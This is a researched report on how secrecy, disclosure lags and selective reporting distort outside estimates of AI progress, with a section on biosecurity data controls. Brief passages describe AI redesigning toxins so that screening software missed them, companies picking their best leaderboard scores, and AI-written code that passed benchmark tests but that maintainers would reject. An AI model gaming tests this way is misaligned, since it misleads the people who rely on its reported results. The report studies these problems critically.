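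Another method is managed access for vetted users. Companies that make DNA to order use software to screen orders for dangerous sequences. In 2023, a Microsoft team led by Bruce Wittmann and Eric Horvitz found that AI could redesign toxins and other harmful proteins so that this software often failed to recognise them. The team worked privately with DNA companies and software developers on a fix for about ten months, and published its findings in *Science* in October 2025. The improved software caught about 97% of the designs that seemed most likely to work. The team tested the designs only on computers, so it could not say how many would have been harmful.

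The paper describes the problem and the fix but leaves out the most sensitive data and code. Researchers who want them apply to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, a non-profit organisation that checks who they are and why they need the material. More dangerous files have stricter conditions. Files can be released later if they become less dangerous. Microsoft provided money to keep the arrangement running.

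*Science* had asked for something similar in December 2011, but no agency would take on the job. The flu case would have been harder anyway, because health laboratories around the world might have needed the details, whereas the Microsoft data mainly interest people who work on screening. The new arrangement is little more than a year old, so it is too early to tell whether it can prevent leaks or treat applicants fairly over a long period.

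In February 2026, researchers from Johns Hopkins University and elsewhere proposed applying the same idea to biological data in general. Their "biosecurity data levels", which resemble laboratory safety levels, would leave most data open and place the strictest controls on new data that could help an AI model make viruses more transmissible or better at evading immunity. This might avoid Evo 2's main weakness, since nobody could retrain a model on data they could not get. But it would do little about data already public, and would work only if laboratories in many countries adopted it.

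### The call not to build mirror life

Many molecules in living things can take two mirror-image forms, but life generally uses only one. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that such a bacterium might evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants, and spread with little to stop it. They asked colleagues not to create one and funders not to pay for it unless strong evidence showed it would be safe. Some of them had previously worked towards making mirror cells.

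The scientists who warned about mirror bacteria thought that building one was at least a decade away, so they could publish a long technical report on the danger without giving anyone an immediate way to cause it. The warning may still have drawn attention to the idea. But, as at Asilomar, they raised the alarm before anyone had a result to suppress, which left time to write rules. A footnote in the American policy of 2026 includes mirror organisms in its funding ban. Huxiu's Chinese-language article *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) reports that no government has yet banned the research by law and that scientists disagree about whether a ban is premature.

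### Does restriction slow defence?

Many microbiologists fear that broad restrictions will make it harder to prepare for epidemics. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2026) objects that the new policy does not clearly distinguish banned research from research that only needs a review, even though the penalties are severe. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, told CIDRAP that the government should fund safer facilities and training instead of prohibiting research that helps detect and treat illness. According to Huxiu, 40 projects that the government suspended in 2025 remain on hold, and about half concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Gigi Gronvall, a biosafety specialist at Johns Hopkins who had welcomed parts of the 2024 policy, thinks the new one is meant to discourage all infectious disease research.

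Supporters of restriction reply that a laboratory accident with an enhanced virus could start a pandemic, which would do far more harm than delaying a few projects. Lipsitch cautiously supported the 2025 order for this reason, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health. Richard Ebright, a microbiologist at Rutgers University, argued in 2012 that oversight would affect very little research. Holtcamp cites one study that flagged 2.9% of 3,444 NIH progress reports as having dual-use potential, and another that flagged 1.6% of 734 research registrations. After a closer review, the second study's researchers decided that none of its flagged projects had produced anything people could readily use to cause harm.

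Those figures support narrow rules more than they support the current policy, which covers every pathogen. Even Lipsitch said in SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* that the policy could be "too permissive" or "too restrictive", depending on how officials apply it. RAND's *A Standardized Framework for Assessing High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) recommends objective criteria that would make decisions more predictable.

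The historical cases do not settle whether dangerous results should be published. Nobody is known to have used the mousepox, H5N1 bird flu or horsepox papers to cause harm, but the fear was of a rare catastrophe, and a few decades without one are weak evidence of how likely it is. The benefits are also hard to measure. Supporters of the H5N1 research said that knowing which mutations to look for would help health officials monitor wild viruses, but this is only one part of monitoring.

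To limit the burden on defensive research, the 2026 policy permits work on essential medical products and lets officials request a 30-day review, instead of the usual 90, when research is needed to respond to a declared emergency. Even 30 days could be a long wait in the first weeks of an epidemic.

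## How does missing evidence bias an outside estimate of progress?

Missing evidence can make progress look slower or faster than it is, depending on why the evidence is missing. A field looks less advanced than it is if developers publish late, and more advanced if they publish only their best results. If they publish nothing, outsiders have to guess whether there is anything to publish, and can err in either direction.

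### Publishing late

Let C(t) be the ability developers have achieved by month t, and let L be the disclosure lag in months. At month t the public sees the ability that existed L months earlier:

P(t) = C(t − L).

If the publication lag is constant, outsiders underestimate the current level of ability but get the trend right, because the public curve has the same shape as the true one, shifted later. The same lag causes a larger error when ability grows faster. If ability doubles every 4 months and the lag is 6 months, developers are one and a half doublings ahead of the public record, so outsiders underestimate their ability by a factor of 2^1.5, or about 2.8. If ability doubled once a year, the same lag would cause them to underestimate it by a factor of about 1.4.

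A changing lag also distorts the trend. If we measure ability in doublings and true progress is steady, the visible slope is the true slope times (1 − L′), where L′ is the number of months the lag grows per month. For example, if the lag grows from 3 months to 9 over a year, the public sees in January what developers could do the previous October, and a year later sees what they could do in April. It has seen 6 months of progress in 12 months, so progress appears half as fast as it is. If ability doubles every 4 months, it rises eightfold over the year but appears to rise 2.8-fold.

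If the lag shrinks from 9 months to 3 instead, the public sees 18 months of progress in a year, and ability appears to rise about 23-fold. Outsiders could easily mistake this for an acceleration. The apparent acceleration has to end, because a lag can't fall below zero. To make steady progress look twice as fast, the lag must shrink by a month every month, so a 9-month lag would run out in 9 months. A growing lag has no such limit and can hide progress for years.

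When the lag between building a model and releasing it shrinks, public models improve faster than the underlying technology. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026), from a research group that tracks trends in AI, found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures of public models' ability. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering and first appeared in late 2024, improved about two to three times as fast as other models. A shrinking lag could explain even a doubling of speed between late 2024 and April 2026 only if it had started at about a year and a half and fallen to nothing. GPT-4's lag was only about seven months, so most of the acceleration is probably real, although the three measures mainly cover mathematics and programming.

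More frequent releases can also look like faster progress. A company that releases its latest model every 6 months, with no other delay, leaves the public 3 months behind on average. If it switches to releasing every 2 months, the average lag falls to 1 month. Epoch AI checked for this by assuming that ability rose steadily between record-setting releases instead of jumping on release day, and its main conclusions held. That check doesn't correct for the time models spend inside a company before release.

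### Publishing the best of many attempts

Suppose a company tests 27 versions of a model that are all equally good. Test scores include some luck, so one version will score highest anyway. If the errors follow a bell curve, the best score will on average be about two standard deviations above the true level. Anyone who sees only that score will overestimate the model, even though the company has reported the score accurately.

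The bias grows slowly with the number of attempts. The best of 2 scores is on average 0.6 standard deviations too high, the best of 10 is 1.5 too high, and the best of 100 is 2.5 too high. A company that starts reporting only its best scores can therefore produce a sudden jump in apparent ability, but can't make progress look steady for long.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined this problem on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. LMArena, which runs the site, converts the votes into scores that account for each opponent's strength. The paper found that Meta privately tested 27 model versions in March 2025, shortly before releasing its Llama 4 models, and that Google tested 10 between January and March. Companies could see the results privately and did not have to publish scores for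 versions they never released.

To measure the effect of luck, Singh and colleagues entered the same model twice under different names. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models between them. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. LMArena objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the identical copies' margins of error overlapped, so chance could explain the gap. That is true, but a company that publishes only its best score benefits from this chance variation. Margins of about 20 points imply a standard deviation of about 10, so the best of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points too high.

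Singh and colleagues disagree with LMArena about how much private testing helps in practice. In their simulation, testing 20 versions raised the best score by about 50 points, though a summary elsewhere in their paper gives about 100 points for 10 versions. LMArena replied that the researchers had chosen the spread of scores arbitrarily, and estimated the boost at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

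Much of the disagreement comes from the two sides counting different things. A 50-point gain from choosing the best of 20 versions requires a standard deviation of about 27 points, which is too large for luck alone, so some versions must really be better. As LMArena points out, choosing a better version is a real improvement, at least in the qualities that the site's visitors reward. LMArena's lower figure is therefore probably closer to the error caused by luck. Both sides had a stake in the answer, since the paper had several authors from Cohere, which enters its own models on the leaderboard.

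Votes cast after the company has chosen its version gradually correct the error. If a score starts 11 points too high and then receives as many new votes as old ones, the combined score will be about 5.5 points too high. Under LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy*, updated in September 2025, a privately tested model's score is preliminary until the model has received enough votes after its release. Any company may test several versions, and the scores of unreleased versions still stay private. Singh and colleagues had asked for a ban on withdrawing scores, which would have let outsiders count the failed attempts.

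Willison pointed out that the Llama 4 version that did so well on the leaderboard was not the one Meta released to the public. New votes can't correct this kind of error, because the score belongs to a different model.

Private testing also lets companies see what visitors ask. When Singh and colleagues increased the share of Chatbot Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on a similar test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena objected that the test used 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so the result doesn't show how much such training would help with human voters.

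### Are the published scores accurate?

Companies that choose which scores to publish may still report those scores honestly. Epoch AI tested eight models released between 2023 and 2025 on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and compared its results with the scores the developers had reported.

| Model | Reported score | Epoch AI's score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 84.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9% | 73.2% |
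| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 67.0% |
| Grok 4 | 87.5% | 87.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1% | 70.7% |
| Mistral Large | 48.6% | 51.3% |

Six of the seven companies that had published scores reported slightly higher ones than Epoch AI found, and the seven averaged 1.1 points higher. Mistral had not published a score, so Epoch AI used one from another evaluator that Mistral had endorsed. None of the eight differences was statistically significant. Each of Epoch AI's scores has a standard error of 2 to 3 points, so chance could easily explain the seven companies' average gap. The comparison makes large exaggeration on this test unlikely, but it covers only one test and one model per company.

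Meta's reported score for Llama 4 Maverick passed this check despite the controversy over its leaderboard entry. GPQA's questions are fixed, so anyone with access to a model can repeat the test, and a company that exaggerated its score would risk getting caught.

An independent check of a company's published scores can't reveal which scores it left out. If two equally good models are compared on ten tests, each will win about five by chance. A company that reports only the five its model won will appear to be ahead on everything, even though every score it published would pass the check. Unpublished drug trials misled doctors in much the same way.

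### Learning from silence

Suppose that each of 100 laboratories has a 30% chance of having achieved some result, so about 30 have it. If laboratories announce 80% of such results, 24 will announce theirs and 6 will keep quiet, along with the 70 that have nothing to announce. The chance that a silent laboratory has the result is then 6 in 76, or about 8%. If laboratories announce only 20%, 24 of the 94 silent ones have it, or about 26%. In general, if p is the initial probability and a is the share of such results that laboratories announce, the probability after silence is

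p(1 − a) / (1 − pa).

Outsiders who don't notice that laboratories have become more secretive will therefore treat silence as stronger evidence of no result than it is. Someone whose assumptions date from when AI companies published freely might still estimate an 8% chance that a silent laboratory has the result, when the correct figure is 26%. The error is more serious for estimates of the most advanced work, because only one laboratory needs to have the result. If five such laboratories are silent and their chances are independent, the probability that at least one has it is about 34% with the high announcement rate and 77% with the low one.

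Silence can even be evidence of a hidden result when researchers who have the result are more likely to stop publishing than those who don't, as with wartime research on fission.

### Should silence count as bad news?

If a seller could easily prove that a product is good but doesn't, buyers have reason to assume the worst. Milgrom (1981) proved a version of this claim in *Good News and Bad News* and noted that Sanford Grossman had made essentially the same argument.

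If five companies sell products with qualities from 1 to 5 and none discloses its quality, buyers assume the average, 3. The companies at 4 and 5 can do better by disclosing, which lowers the average of the silent ones to 2. The company at 3 then discloses, followed by the one at 2. Only the worst company has no reason to disclose, and buyers can work out its quality from its silence. Economists call this unravelling.

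Milgrom assumed that sellers can hide facts but not falsify them, that disclosure costs nothing, and that buyers can tell when a seller is hiding something. In his analysis of buyers who can take in only some of the evidence, sellers report their best results, and buyers assume that the unreported ones are no better than the worst one reported. People could read a company's chosen benchmark scores in the same way, but only if they knew which other tests it had run. Milgrom suggested studying cases where nobody can verify how many results a seller has, but didn't do so himself. Outsiders face this problem when companies privately test many versions of a model.

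Unravelling can stop early if disclosure is costly, for example because competitors learn from it. Zhu (2015), in *Discretionary Disclosure*, describes a 1983 model by the accounting scholar Robert Verrecchia in which companies disclose only news good enough to justify the cost. Silence may therefore mean bad or moderately good news.

In a simplified version, companies' values are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and disclosure costs 10. If every company below a threshold stays silent, investors will value the silent ones at half that threshold. A company at the threshold does equally well by disclosing or staying silent, so its value minus 10 equals half its value, and the threshold is 20. If disclosure costs 30, the threshold rises to 60, and if it costs more than 50, no company discloses. If disclosure is free, every company discloses, as in Milgrom's model.

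In this example, disclosure costs every company the same amount, so the best companies still disclose unless that cost is very high. AI companies may behave differently because their most valuable methods are probably also the most costly to reveal. They could therefore withhold their best results as well as their worst.

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information that would be of no use to competitors. One of his answers is that investors don't know whether the managers have the information. Suppose disclosure is free and companies' values are spread evenly from 0 to 100, but only half the companies know their own value. Companies that know their value is below about 41 will then stay silent, because investors can't distinguish them from companies that don't know. If nine-tenths of companies know their value, the threshold falls to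 about 24, because investors have more reason to suspect that a silent company is hiding bad news. Similarly, a missing benchmark score suggests a poor result more strongly when every company uses the benchmark than when the benchmark is new.

People may not be suspicious enough of silence, even when it is bad news. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) had participants play a game in which one player could reveal information to another or withhold it. Players tended to reveal good news and withhold bad news, but many receivers were not sceptical enough about withheld information unless they got repeated feedback. People who follow AI seldom get such feedback, because hidden results rarely come out.

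Silence is most suspicious when a company is selling a product and could easily prove that it works. Theranos is a good example, since it could have let outsiders test its machines without revealing how they worked. A company has no customers to persuade about an unreleased model, so its silence is much weaker evidence that the model is poor.

### Methods that never reach a paper

Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress, meaning improvement in AI methods, by how much less computing power it takes to train a model to the same level of ability. One way to estimate it is to test published methods and combine their gains, but this leaves out secret methods. Suppose published methods make training three times as efficient each year, and secret methods double that gain to six times. An estimate based only on published methods will then be too low by a factor of 2 after one year and 8 after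 three.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found what might look like a gap left by missing evidence. An earlier study had estimated that training became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues trained small models with and without various published improvements, which explained less than a tenfold gain. They estimated from other papers that the remaining published improvements also contributed less than tenfold. Together, these improvements explain less than a 100-fold gain, leaving a factor of more than 220 unexplained.

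They attribute most of this gap to published methods that help more as models get larger. The transformer needed about 8 times less computing power than an older design to reach one level of performance, and 29 times less to reach a higher one. Extrapolated to the computing power used in 2023, known methods accounted for a 3,360-fold gain, leaving a factor of about 6.5 unexplained. Secret methods, better training data, or errors in either estimate might each explain some of that. As Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out, the extrapolation runs about five orders of magnitude beyond the experiments. Most of the period also predates the secrecy of 2023.

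Researchers can also infer hidden methods from the models themselves. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) used test scores for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They estimated how much of the variation came from computing power, industry-wide improvements, and lasting differences between companies. Company differences explained 14% to 18%. Microsoft, the most efficient company, got about 60 times as much from its computing power as small developers did, while DeepSeek got 2.3 times as much. Among the most capable models, however, computing power explained 80% to 90% of performance.

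This approach can detect the effects of a secret method even if no one has described it, as long as the company has used the method in a released model. It can't separate those effects from the effects of better data or engineering. Microsoft's figure may partly reflect training on text written by larger models, since the calculation leaves out the resources used to train those models. A secret method that a company adopts partway through the period may show up as unexplained variation. That variation was large, with some models more than 40 times as efficient as others even after allowing for company and release date.

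The calculation also requires the amount of computing power used for each model, which companies often keep secret. If outsiders underestimate it, they will credit better methods with gains that came from more computing power. Epoch AI found published estimates of annual efficiency gains ranging from 1.1-fold to 300-fold, and attributed the uncertainty mainly to poor data. Public data are especially scarce for post-training, the later stages of training in which models learn skills such as reasoning. The newsletter's author guessed that efficiency improves about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and 50-fold.

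Forecasts of how quickly smaller developers will catch up also depend on how many methods companies keep secret. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) assumes that better methods benefit every developer, but acknowledges that companies may not share some of them, which could slow catch-up substantially. Outsiders have a similar problem estimating how much AI speeds up AI research. METR (2026) noted in July that the public tasks used to test this often don't resemble frontier research.

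### Correcting for each error

| Mechanism | Direction of error | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Constant delay | Level too low, trend right | Add the progress expected during the lag |
| Growing delay | Level too low, progress looks too slow | Date results by when developers obtained them |
| Shrinking delay | Progress looks too fast for a while | Check whether the lag was ever long enough to explain the acceleration |
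| Best of many attempts | Level too high | Count all attempts, and retest the winner |
| Only favourable tests published | Level too high | Have outsiders choose the tests |
| Silence from a laboratory that rarely announces results | Level too low if outsiders assume it has nothing | Estimate how often it announces such results |
| Silence from a seller that could cheaply prove its claims | Level too high if outsiders assume it is protecting something | Treat the missing proof as bad news |
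| Secret methods | Progress in methods too low if outsiders count only published ones | Compare models' performance with the computing power used to train them |
| Secret computing power | Progress in methods too high if outsiders underestimate the computing power | Get developers to disclose it, at least to an auditor |

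## How far does the public record of AI lag behind the laboratories?

Where the dates are known, companies had their best AI models for about three to seven months before the public could use them, though outsiders sometimes learned of a model's abilities sooner. The delay matters more than it used to because models now seem to improve faster. However, data from inside OpenAI and Google suggest that benchmark scores exaggerate how much real work the models can do. Outsiders can therefore underestimate how capable companies' unreleased models are and still overestimate how useful they are.

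### From training to release

OpenAI kept GPT-4 private for about seven months after it finished training, but it disclosed a later model's ability without waiting to release it. In July 2025, within days of the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, OpenAI announced that an experimental model had reached the gold-medal standard and that it would not release a model that good at mathematics for several months. Similarly, Anthropic published test results for Claude Mythos Preview two months before ordinary customers could use a comparable model.

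METR's November 2026 study of Anthropic gives more recent dates. The Indian Express lists when three unreleased models finished training, which METR knew only by their codenames.

| Model | Training finished | Public release | Time inside the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | August 2022 | March 14, 2023 | About 7 months |
| Anthropic's Model 2 | July 2026 | None by November 5 | More than 3 months |
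| Anthropic's Model 3 | August–September 2026 | None by November 5 | At least 5 weeks |
| Anthropic's Model 4 | September–October 2026 | None by November 5 | At least 5 days |

The figures for Anthropic are minimums, because the models were still unreleased when METR published its study. Because the models are identified by codenames, readers cannot tell whether any of them became Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on November 9. If Model 2 did, Anthropic had it for three to four months before release. An average of only released models would be too low, because it would omit models that are never released, such as the one Anthropic has kept since 2022.

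Even after a company releases a model, it can do more with it than outsiders can. Peter Wildeford, an AI forecaster quoted by Mowshowitz, thinks companies run their models with something like 10,000 times as much computing power as ordinary users can. His figure is offhand, but a company can certainly run many more copies of its model on a problem than most customers could afford.

To convert months of delay into a gap in ability, one needs to know how fast models improve. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines scores from many benchmarks into a single number, and Anthropic keeps its own version, the AECI, which includes internal tests. In spring 2026 Anthropic estimated that the AECI had risen at 15.5 points per year until the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, and at 28.8 points per year afterwards. The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are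 Wrong*, describes a rule of thumb that each five-point rise in the ECI doubles the length of the tasks a model can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long they would take a person.

On those figures, with a four-month delay, someone who judged Anthropic by its public models would have underestimated the length of these tasks by a factor of about 2 before the acceleration and nearly 4 after it. This calculation is rough because the rule comes from the public index and the two scales differ somewhat.

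This delay is separate from the gap between open-weight models, which anyone can download, and closed ones. Researchers measure that gap by comparing public models. If the best open-weight model matches a closed model released three months earlier, and the closed model's developer has an internal model four months ahead of its public one, the open-weight model is about seven months behind the internal one. The open-weight developer may have unreleased models too. The public gap can also shrink without anyone catching up, when the leading companies hold models back for longer.

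### METR's study of Anthropic

METR's staff examined Anthropic's internal data from August 12 to October 29, 2026. They saw scores for unreleased models, the computing power used in training, records of how efficient the training methods had become, staff numbers and internal surveys. They also held about 15 interviews, which excluded the most sensitive topics. Anthropic declined to provide some information. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, METR accepts no payment for its work, although AI companies give it free use of their models.

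METR's estimate of a 1.9-fold speedup compares how fast the AECI rose before and after October 2025. It means that Anthropic made about as much progress in one year as it would have made in two at the old rate. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic had already published, alongside its Haiku 5.5 model, a lower figure of 1.7 that leaves out the newest unreleased models.

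Estimates of how much AI progress has accelerated depend on where the analyst places the turning point. In Anthropic's spring figures, moving it from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, released about ten weeks later, raised the apparent acceleration from 1.9-fold to 4.3-fold. Very few models came after the later date, so one strong model, Mythos Preview, could change the result greatly.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice the earlier rate on well-specified tasks. Its confidence interval was 1.5 to 2.8, but it would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. METR notes that the index concentrates on tasks with checkable answers, where AI may be improving fastest, and that Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later rate look fast by comparison. On the other hand, some growth rates had risen further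 in recent months, and the index has sometimes understated how much a model's practical effects were growing.

Naam attributes much of the acceleration in Anthropic's public models to the company catching up with competitors. Epoch AI found that the best ECI score from any company began rising about 90% faster in April 2024, long before METR's turning point. Part of what METR measured could therefore be Anthropic joining an acceleration that outsiders could already see.

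METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. Its best guess was that about 80% of the speedup by October 2026 came from using AI in research, mostly as an assistant to human researchers. It was much less sure of this figure, and thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. Their finding doesn't necessarily conflict with METR's, because a company can also spend more on staff and experiments.

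Readers can't settle this disagreement because Anthropic redacted parts of the roughly 100-page report that METR submitted. Their agreement allowed Anthropic to remove any non-public information, and allowed METR to publish its main conclusions and say whether they depended on what Anthropic had removed. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a post that ETV Bharat reproduces, writing that the causes of the speedup were commercially sensitive and that publishing them risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster".

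Earlier in the year, companies had been more open with METR about the danger that AI agents might act against their developers' wishes. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and, with a few exceptions that METR noted, redacted nothing important to the report's conclusions. The difference supports McCandlish's explanation, since a competitor could learn much more from the causes of faster research than from most safety tests.

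Readers can still conclude quite a lot from the Anthropic study. The rise in benchmark scores is the best-supported finding, because METR published the estimate with its margin of error and Anthropic's earlier figures are consistent with it. The 80% figure deserves less confidence, because it depends more on private evidence, which METR and Anthropic researchers found hard to interpret. Readers also cannot check METR's finding that nothing obvious will stop progress in the next 12 months. METR said it had changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times as it received more detailed information, so someone who saw only part of the evidence could easily reach a different view.

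### OpenAI and Anthropic publish their training losses

On November 22, 2026, OpenAI published the pretraining losses of its models since GPT-3.5. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* notes that leading companies usually treat such data as trade secrets. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that the figures would help competitors see where the company stood, but thought the need for shared safety measures outweighed this. He wanted companies to agree on loss levels that none would pass until they had better ways to monitor their models.

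A model reads text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives a probability to each possible next token. If it gives probability pᵢ to the token that actually comes next, its loss over N tokens is

L = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N).

OpenAI measured loss, which is zero when every prediction is perfect, on a fixed sample of its own computer code that it had kept out of training. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for the model that began to solve open mathematical problems. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of about 37%, 40% and 47% for the right token.

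Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and then fell steeply from GPT-5.3 onwards. METR calculated from OpenAI's figures that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws, which relate a model's loss to its size and training, would have predicted a slowdown. An unreleased model from November had a lower loss than any model the public could use.

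Pachocki attributed the acceleration mainly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and less to automation. METR attributed a much larger share of Anthropic's acceleration to AI. The two companies may differ, but the estimates also differ in scope, since OpenAI's covers only pretraining and METR's covers the finished models.

Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who writes about AI, worried that the shape of OpenAI's curve might be an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubted this but thought it possible, partly because OpenAI had tested the models on a fairly small amount of text. OpenAI used the same sample for every model, so chance should affect comparisons between models less than it affects individual scores. But the sample was one company's code, which may be a poor guide to progress on other kinds of text.

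The way models divide text into tokens may also distort the comparison. OpenAI changed its method between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the published figures may not correct for this. If the newer method packs more text into each token, each token is harder to predict, so the loss looks worse even if the model is just as good. If it splits the same code into 5% fewer tokens, for example, GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 would be equivalent to about 0.86 under the old method. The fall since GPT-3.5 would then be 0.13 instead of 0.09, and the apparent sevenfold acceleration would be about four- or fivefold. Such an error could explain part of the early flat stretch, but not the steep fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed its method again.

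Microsoft soon published a score for its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's test, dividing text the same way. The score, 0.819, was close to that of the base model for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This makes it somewhat less likely that OpenAI's scores improved only because its models had become more familiar with OpenAI's code, although the two companies work closely together.

Anthropic replied on December 4. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, published the company's loss curve and argued that loss alone would be a poor basis for limits. Reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success, can greatly improve the model without changing its pretraining loss. The table shows some of the figures he used to support this, as reported by the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *Anthropic 回应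 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*.

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Almost the same for all three Claude models | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | | 140 |

o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o on the AECI, nearly a year and a half of progress at Anthropic's earlier rate, but an outsider who had seen only the losses would have concluded that OpenAI made almost no progress between the two models. A limit based on loss would also have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. No one could have worked out from the losses alone that a model at 0.76 would start to solve famous problems. Pachocki wrote that nobody could have known in advance which abilities would appear at which level.

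Kaplan's charts included three internal Anthropic models, dated August, September and November 2026. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), the November model scored well above Fable 5.2, the strongest model Anthropic had released. Some of the three are probably the models METR had studied under codenames. These models and OpenAI's November model show that in late 2026 both companies had better models than the ones they were selling.

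Anthropic's quick reply surprised some observers. Mowshowitz had thought that the law on newly listed companies might prevent it from publishing such figures until December 14. Nathan Calvin, a policy advocate he quotes, strongly suspected that Anthropic had given similar figures to METR and then redacted them. If he was right, Anthropic published within a month the kind of figures it had just treated as too sensitive to print, which suggests that competitors' disclosures can change what a company chooses to keep secret.

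### Did secrecy mislead the forecasters?

Secrecy explains only a small part of why forecasters underestimated AI. In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. The general public and superforecasters, who have unusually good records at predicting world events, were among the furthest off. AI experts did better but still expected too little, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

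Most of these forecasts were about future public results, such as benchmark scores and revenue. A constant delay before release does not spoil such forecasts, because it shifts the starting point and the outcome equally. Even if laboratories had shown everybody their best models at the start, forecasters would have seen only roughly the next six months of public progress and would still have had to guess the following year.

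Some forecasts were so far off that they also suggest misjudgement. Todd, who was more optimistic than most, predicted that the best score on FrontierMath, a test of very difficult mathematics, would reach 32% by the end of 2026. It reached 94% by September. The superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of the year, but by Todd's count it had reached $100 billion in July. How much customers would pay was not a laboratory secret, and even the companies could not have known it for certain.

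Company leaders may have done better because they had seen unreleased models. But they also have reasons to be optimistic in public whatever they have seen, and optimism happened to be nearly right in these 18 months. To distinguish inside knowledge from habitual optimism, one would have to check whether they predicted too much progress in years when AI advanced more slowly.

Secrecy matters more for estimates of how fast research is going inside a company, since no public score measures that directly. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration before it saw Anthropic's data. Yet about six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5 in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5. People who were astonished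 by METR's figure had either missed that estimate or not believed it. It is reasonable to distrust a company's claims about itself, but in this case distrust led people to discount a claim that independent reviewers soon supported.

### The evidence from real work

Naam argues that the more serious error is to overestimate AI, because benchmarks make it look far more capable than it is at real work. He relies on figures that OpenAI and Google released about how their own staff use AI. Models succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Naam had raised the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous instructions and faulty tools.

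Estimates based on benchmark scores were roughly nine hours for OpenAI, 33 times as long as the OpenAI figure, and roughly six hours for Google, 41 times as long as Google's. Naam adds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations from benchmarks suggest. If he is right about the trend as well as the level, outsiders who follow benchmarks are also overestimating the speed of progress.

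Part of the gap comes from how people measure task length. METR's benchmark uses the time a generally skilled programmer would need, but someone who knows the project well may finish the same task up to ten times faster. Since OpenAI's staff are specialists working on their own code, adjusting for this could reduce a 33-fold gap to about threefold. Naam thinks tenfold is the upper limit for this effect, so he does not believe it explains the whole gap.

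Once a model can reliably do simple jobs, researchers inside a company may also hand it harder and less clearly defined ones, which holds down its measured success rate even as the model improves. An 80% success rate is also a demanding standard. A model that solves a difficult problem only a third of the time can be very useful if a researcher can quickly check the result, but useless if checking takes as long as doing the work.

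Independent evidence supports Naam's main point. METR's *Notes* describes a March 2026 study of code that AI agents wrote for a popular programming benchmark. The code passed the benchmark's automatic tests, but the software's maintainers would have rejected about half of it. METR also says its estimate for Anthropic applies to well-specified tasks, and it is unsure how far the acceleration extends to messier ones.

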